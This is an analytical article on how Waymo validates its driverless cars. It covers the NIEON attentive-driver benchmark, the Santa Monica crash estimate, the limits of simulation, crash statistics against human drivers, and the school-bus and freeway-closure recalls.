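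The researchers tested the NIEON model on 16 of the 39 responder cases. They left out the 3 rear-end crashes, which neither driver could have prevented, and the 20 that the Waymo Driver had avoided without an urgent manoeuvre. Of the 16, the Waymo Driver avoided 12 and the model avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the Waymo Driver cut the total risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%.

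A difference of two crashes is too small to mean much. If the two drivers were equally good, the Waymo Driver would come out ahead in both about one time in four. Its lower injury risk in all six cases where the model crashed is stronger evidence. The Waymo Driver reduced the risk mainly by reacting earlier, and in three of the six cases the model had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. However, both drivers were tested on the same reconstructions in the same simulator, so an error in either could affect all six comparisons.

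The follow-up makes the original result look less remarkable. In these 16 cases, a sober driver who was watching the road would have achieved most of the Waymo Driver's improvement over the real drivers. 16% of the original injury risk would have remained with such a driver, compared with 7% with the Waymo Driver. That difference would still be valuable if it held up on real roads.

The comparison covers only collision avoidance. The simulated human takes over from the Waymo Driver once the conflict has begun, so it starts with the Waymo Driver's speed and position. In one case this made the simulated human do slightly worse than the real driver, who had been travelling a little below the speed limit while the Waymo Driver was at the limit. The model therefore can't show whether a careful person would have approached more slowly.

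Dolgov described this kind of benchmark to George in 2024. He said that Waymo builds models of "an attentive, very good human driver", compares its driving with them in specific events, and requires itself to do well against them. He conceded that whether such a driver exists was a good question. He did not cite the Chandler results, and he presented the benchmark as one of several methods that Waymo considers together before deciding that a system is ready.

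### The Santa Monica estimate

In January 2026 Waymo used such a model to defend its car's driving in a real crash. On the morning of 23 January, one of its driverless cars hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and was crossing quickly from between two stopped vehicles, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary findings of the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. She reported minor injuries and didn't need to go to hospital.

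Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Waymo said the difference demonstrated the car's safety benefit. It did not name the paper behind the model, say when the modeled driver would have reacted, or give a margin of error.

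Outsiders can check whether the estimate is plausible, but not whether it is right. A car that slows from speed *v*₀ to *v* at a constant deceleration *a* covers a distance of

*d* = (*v*₀² − *v*²) / 2*a*

At the 2022 study's braking rate of 8.3 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes about 3 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 takes about 1.1. If both cars would have hit the child at the same spot, the human started braking 1.9 metres later, which at 17 miles per hour is a quarter of a second. That is a believable difference in reaction time between a computer and an attentive person. But if the person had reacted a tenth of a second earlier or later than the model predicts, the impact speed would have been roughly 12 or 16 miles per hour instead of 14, so Waymo should have published a range.

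The choice of starting speed matters even more. By the same formula, a human who approached at 12 miles per hour and braked over the same 1.1 metres would have hit the child at about 7 miles per hour, nearly as slowly as Waymo's car did. A driver who saw children and a line of cars outside a school might well have been going that slowly. The NIEON model can't be used to test whether a human would have approached more slowly, because it starts at the Waymo car's speed. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into a closely related question, whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how near it was to a school at drop-off time.

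It is unclear whether the car had been speeding. According to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, a local news report, it was probably exceeding the 15-mile-per-hour limit in the school zone moments before the crash. The NTSB places the crash about 40 feet past the end of that zone, where the limit was 25. Even accelerating gently, a car would go from 15 to 17 miles per hour in that distance, so it could have left the school zone within the limit.

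In June 2026 Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON that it developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) says that ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts altogether. Waymo released the research code under a non-commercial licence, which gives outsiders much more to examine. But the research is not independent. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the published paper, discloses that four of its authors worked for Waymo and that the company paid for part of the university's work.

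The 14-mile-per-hour figure came from the older model, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), and both federal investigations were still open when ReD appeared. Researchers could now use ReD to ask whether a careful driver would have slowed before the child came into view, but for this crash they would also need Waymo's recording of the street.

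## What simulation can and cannot show about safety on real roads

Waymo's engineers can use simulation to support three claims about a new version of the driving software. The most modest is that it does no worse than the old version in situations they already know about. The other two are that it can handle a particular kind of danger, such as a car running a red light, and that it will crash less often than people do. The simulator has to do something different to support each one, and good results for one claim are weak evidence for the others.

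### Three claims

Engineers check that a new version is no worse than the old one by running both through the same scenes and comparing the results. The simulator can be fairly crude, because most of its errors affect both versions alike. If simulated pedestrians walk too slowly, both versions get an easier test. The comparison becomes unreliable when an error helps one version more than the other. For example, if simulated drivers yield too readily, a version that drives more aggressively benefits more.

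Coverage is the bigger problem. Suppose a change makes the software go wrong in one in 200 school bus encounters. A test set with 100 varied encounters will miss the fault 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), and a set with no school buses will always miss it.

Showing that the software can handle red-light runners takes more realism. The other car has to arrive at plausible speeds and angles, and the simulated sensors must not detect it earlier than real ones would. Engineers don't need to know how often people run red lights to test what happens when someone does, but the results apply only to red-light runners.

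A claim about the overall crash rate has to cover everything the car will meet. The rate *R* can be written as

*R* = Σ *f*ᵢ*p*ᵢ + *u*

where *f*ᵢ is how often situation *i* comes up per million miles, *p*ᵢ is the chance that the software crashes in it, and *u* is the rate of crashes in situations that the simulator doesn't contain. Simulation can estimate *p*. Engineers have to get *f* from real roads, and they can't learn *u* from the simulator at all.

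Suppose people have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles and the simulated situations add up to 0.4 for the software. The software then looks more than nine times safer. But if *u* is 1, its total rate is 1.4, which makes it less than three times safer, and the engineers will find this out only after the cars have driven many real miles.

### Where simulation sits in the release process

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, written by Webb and colleagues and published by Waymo in 2020, describes the company's release process in detail. It sets out separate methods for the hardware, the driving behaviour and the company's operations. Waymo's staff examine the results of all these methods and then apply engineering judgement before approving a release, so they do not decide on the basis of a simulation score alone.

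Collision avoidance testing is one of the methods that depend most on simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes the method, which covers urgent conflicts that another road user starts. Engineers collect these conflicts from human crash data, Waymo's own driving and experts who know the operating domain. They build simulations from test-track or public-road recordings, or from synthetic sensor data. Then they compare the Waymo Driver's collisions and risk of serious injury with those of the NIEON model, the simulated attentive driver that Waymo also used in its follow-up to the Chandler study.

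This tests how the software handles known dangers. It puts the Waymo Driver in the responder's role, so it isn't designed to find mistakes the Waymo Driver makes in calm traffic, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

Other parts of the process have to catch those. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò et al., 2025) sets out twelve criteria for approving a release. Collision avoidance testing is one, and others include predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and monitoring of cars already in service. Predicting collision risk means trying to estimate the overall crash rate before release, which has all the difficulties described above.

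Waymo still describes simulation as a step before the final decision to deploy. In December 2025, it wrote that after testing an improvement in the Simulator, it deploys it only if it can confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework. In August 2026, it added that expert human judgement supplements the numbers.

### What Dolgov and Waymo concede

When George and Dolgov discussed in 2024 what level of safety is good enough, Dolgov said there was no "super simple, short answer". He first cited road statistics, which then showed that Waymo's cars had about 3.5 times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and about half as many police-reported crashes. He also cited the comparison with a model of an attentive driver and a joint study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found no injury claims over 3.8 million miles. He said Waymo decides by considering the results of these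 and other methods together.

On Cheeky Pint in March 2026, Dolgov said that Waymo could not take the driver it uses in San Francisco and "just plop down in London". It first had to collect data, specialise the system and validate it. He said Waymo builds and evaluates the system by operating domain (freeways, snow, fog, density and so on), then checks whether a given city falls within that domain. He also said he could think of no aspect of driving that the core technology didn't support. Even if the technology can handle every aspect of driving, Waymo still has to show that each software release does so reliably.

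Dolgov returned to validation in a 2026 talk at the startup investor Y Combinator. According to a machine-written summary, Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, he named it as one of four differences between AI in the physical world and purely digital AI, along with the consequences of errors, the need for fast reactions and the shortage of data. A software company can improve a digital product with user feedback after release, but developers need very high confidence in a driverless car from the first day.

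Waymo went further in its December 2025 post, which doesn't carry Dolgov's name. It said that "no amount of simulation" could replicate the range of situations the Waymo Driver meets when it is fully in charge, and that human-driven data collection and operation with a test driver couldn't either. This claim is convenient for Waymo, which has far more driverless miles than its American rivals, but it also seems right, since it amounts to saying that *u* is never zero.

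It is hard to act on both statements, because Waymo needs high confidence before it removes the driver but can get some of the evidence only afterwards. Waymo therefore expands in stages. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. Expanding in stages limits the harm a missed fault can do, but people on those roads still bear some of the risk.

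### The road record

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million rider-only miles. They were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to company figures quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These two numbers imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo against 1,026 for the human benchmark, or 0.68 and 3.8 per million miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that Waymo had not previously stated its results as crashes avoided, and that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists. (The 841 are crashes, not injuries as that headline has it.)

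Nobody can observe the 1,026 crashes, so the result depends on how Waymo builds the benchmark. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) explains the method, which divides police-reported crashes by estimates of how far people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. The method also raises the human crash rate to account for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

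That correction can't explain the result, though critics sometimes object to it. If the 2026 benchmark includes it, removing it would lower the benchmark from 1,026 crashes to about 700 and Waymo's reduction from 82% to roughly 73%. Chance matters even less, because the random error on Waymo's count of 185 crashes is only about 7%. A more serious problem is that the benchmark describes the average driver, including drunk and distracted ones, in cars that are often older than Waymo's. The comparison therefore shows that Waymo's cars crash less than the traffic around them, but not that they crash less than a sober person in a new car would.

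Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reported 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). We can't compare this 68% reduction directly with Waymo's 82%, because Waymo's figure covers only injury crashes and a much longer distance.

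The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception to the good results. An overall percentage therefore depends partly on where the cars drive, and the Phoenix figure would have been a poor forecast for San Francisco. This supports Dolgov's view that Waymo has to validate again before entering London.

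Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was more sceptical of the study, arguing that crash data for driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentage, but only a very large sorting error could account for the whole gap between 1.28 and 4.06.

Waymo's driverless cars haven't yet driven enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths. Their total is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require even of a fleet with no deaths. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, and an equally deadly fleet would have a 43% chance of causing two or fewer. Waymo's record already includes a fatal crash from January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of cars waiting at a light, one of them an unoccupied Waymo, and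 killed a person in another car. Nobody would blame the Waymo Driver for that, but with only about three deaths expected, a few decisions about which deaths to include could change the result.

Serious injuries are the best substitute for deaths as a measure of safety. Waymo's September figure was 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Deaths are very likely lower too, since most of what makes a crash fatal also makes it serious, but the reduction could be much larger or smaller. Speeding and drunkenness play a larger part in fatal crashes, which favours Waymo, but a rare software fault at freeway speed could kill several people at once.

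### Has anyone checked the predictions?

The most direct way to validate Waymo's simulator would be to record the crash rate it predicts for a release or a city and compare that with the rate later observed. Neither Waymo nor anyone else appears to have published such a comparison.

A 2020 paper by Schwall and colleagues, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, comes close to testing simulated results against real ones. It covers 6.1 million miles of driving in the Phoenix area, mostly with a test driver at the wheel. Waymo simulated what would have happened if those drivers had not taken over, and reported 29 simulated contacts alongside 18 real ones. But the paper adds the two together instead of comparing them, and nobody can observe what a car would have done if its test driver had not intervened.

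Waymo now drives enough to properly test its simulator's injury-crash predictions against real crashes. If the simulator predicted 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo should see about 35 in the next 50 million miles. Driving that far would take about three months at its current pace of over 4 million miles a week. A count between roughly 23 and 47 would be consistent with the prediction, while a count of 70 would mean the simulator had missed something important. Waymo may already make this comparison internally, since predicted collision risk is one of its release criteria. If Waymo published it, outsiders would learn more about the simulator than they could from any total of simulated miles.

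### The school buses

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software already had a feature to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. This feature had caused no known trouble with school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

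Waymo had deployed the release broadly by mid-September. On 22 September one of its cars slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and passed it before the stop arm retracted. Waymo's monitoring picked up the event, but engineers only later recognised it as the first of its kind. They found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo counted 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

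This is a regression, which comparing a new version with an old one should catch. Catching it wouldn't have required a very sophisticated simulator. A stopped bus behaves much the same way whatever the car behind it does, so even log replay could have exposed the fault, given enough recorded encounters and a rule that the car must remain stopped while the stop arm is out.

The school bus case establishes that the release process as a whole, including simulation, let through a fault that road monitoring then found. It doesn't establish that simulation itself failed. Waymo doesn't mention simulation in the filing, and says of the correction only that it followed "successful validation". Engineers may have had no suitable school bus scenes, or only scenes in which the car happened not to conclude that it was in the way. The fault may also have appeared in a few runs without anyone treating it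 as serious. These explanations call for different remedies, and the public record doesn't favour any of them.

### The freeway closures

Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that freeways are uneventful most of the time but have a long tail of complicated events, and that speed makes the consequences worse. A month later, on 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some operational fixes in place. On 18 May seven more cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones.

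Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In its filing, Waymo blamed a failure to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help more. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

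In November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The same week, another car appeared to try to get around a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The department stressed that these incidents happened after the corrective actions that followed May.

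According to Paoletto, Waymo replied that nobody had crashed or been hurt in the Route 101 incidents. Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets, then issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one because cars entered closed freeway lanes and one because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes. At the end of November Waymo still had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem.

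Whether simulation could have caught the May fault depends on its cause. If the software detected the cones but gave priority to another hazard, engineers could have found the error in a simulation without sensor data, provided the scene included both the cones and the other hazard. If the software failed to recognise the closure, they would have needed realistic sensor data, as with the pedestrian hidden behind the bus.

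Waymo doesn't mention simulation in this filing either, so we can't tell which closures its engineers had simulated before April. We can learn somewhat more from the November incidents. Waymo says it tests improvements in the Simulator before release, so the June software had presumably passed tests on construction zones. If so, those tests did not adequately represent the closures its cars would meet over the next four and a half months. But this is an inference from Waymo's general account of its process, and the November incidents may have had a new cause. The operational measures may also have failed in places where the software was never supposed to be the main protection.

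The hand-signal recall shows that a company can describe a capability that is far from validated. In August, Waymo had used a police officer's hand signals as its example of a scene that the Gemini-trained part of its system helps the car understand.

### The critics' case

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that fewer crashes overall are not sufficient if the car drives negligently in particular situations or moves risk onto vulnerable people. This objection can apply to Waymo even if we accept its average. Passing a stopped school bus is a clear example, because the rule against it protects children who may run across the road without looking. An otherwise excellent record would not excuse a human driver who did this.

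The objection is stronger for software because one release can put the same fault in many cars, whereas one person's misjudgment of a school bus doesn't spread to other drivers. Within weeks, Waymo's August 2025 release gave 3,067 cars the same fault in handling school buses, at a time when the company's crash statistics were very good. Nobody could have detected the fault from those statistics, because they described earlier software and counted only crashes.

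David Zipper, who writes about transport policy, has argued that it is too early to conclude that robotaxis are safer than human drivers, and that cities already have proven ways to reduce deaths, such as slower streets and better public transport. He is right that the data can't settle the question for deaths, but his caution about injuries looks harder to defend after the IIHS study and 271 million miles of driving. His point about alternatives holds whatever the simulator or the road record shows, because cities have limited money and attention even if they want both safer streets and safer taxis.

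Waymo answers both mainly with its road record, which shows a larger reduction for pedestrians and cyclists. That is a good answer to the worry about moving risk onto vulnerable people, at least for injuries. Waymo also told NHTSA in a filing that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the school buses. Before deciding on a recall, the company's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

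The comparison with human drivers helps in judging how much harm the fault was likely to do. But Koopman is asking whether Waymo should have released software that broke a basic rule the previous version apparently followed, and the comparison doesn't settle that. Waymo issued a recall even though the fault had caused no collisions, which suggests that in practice the company accepts much of his argument.
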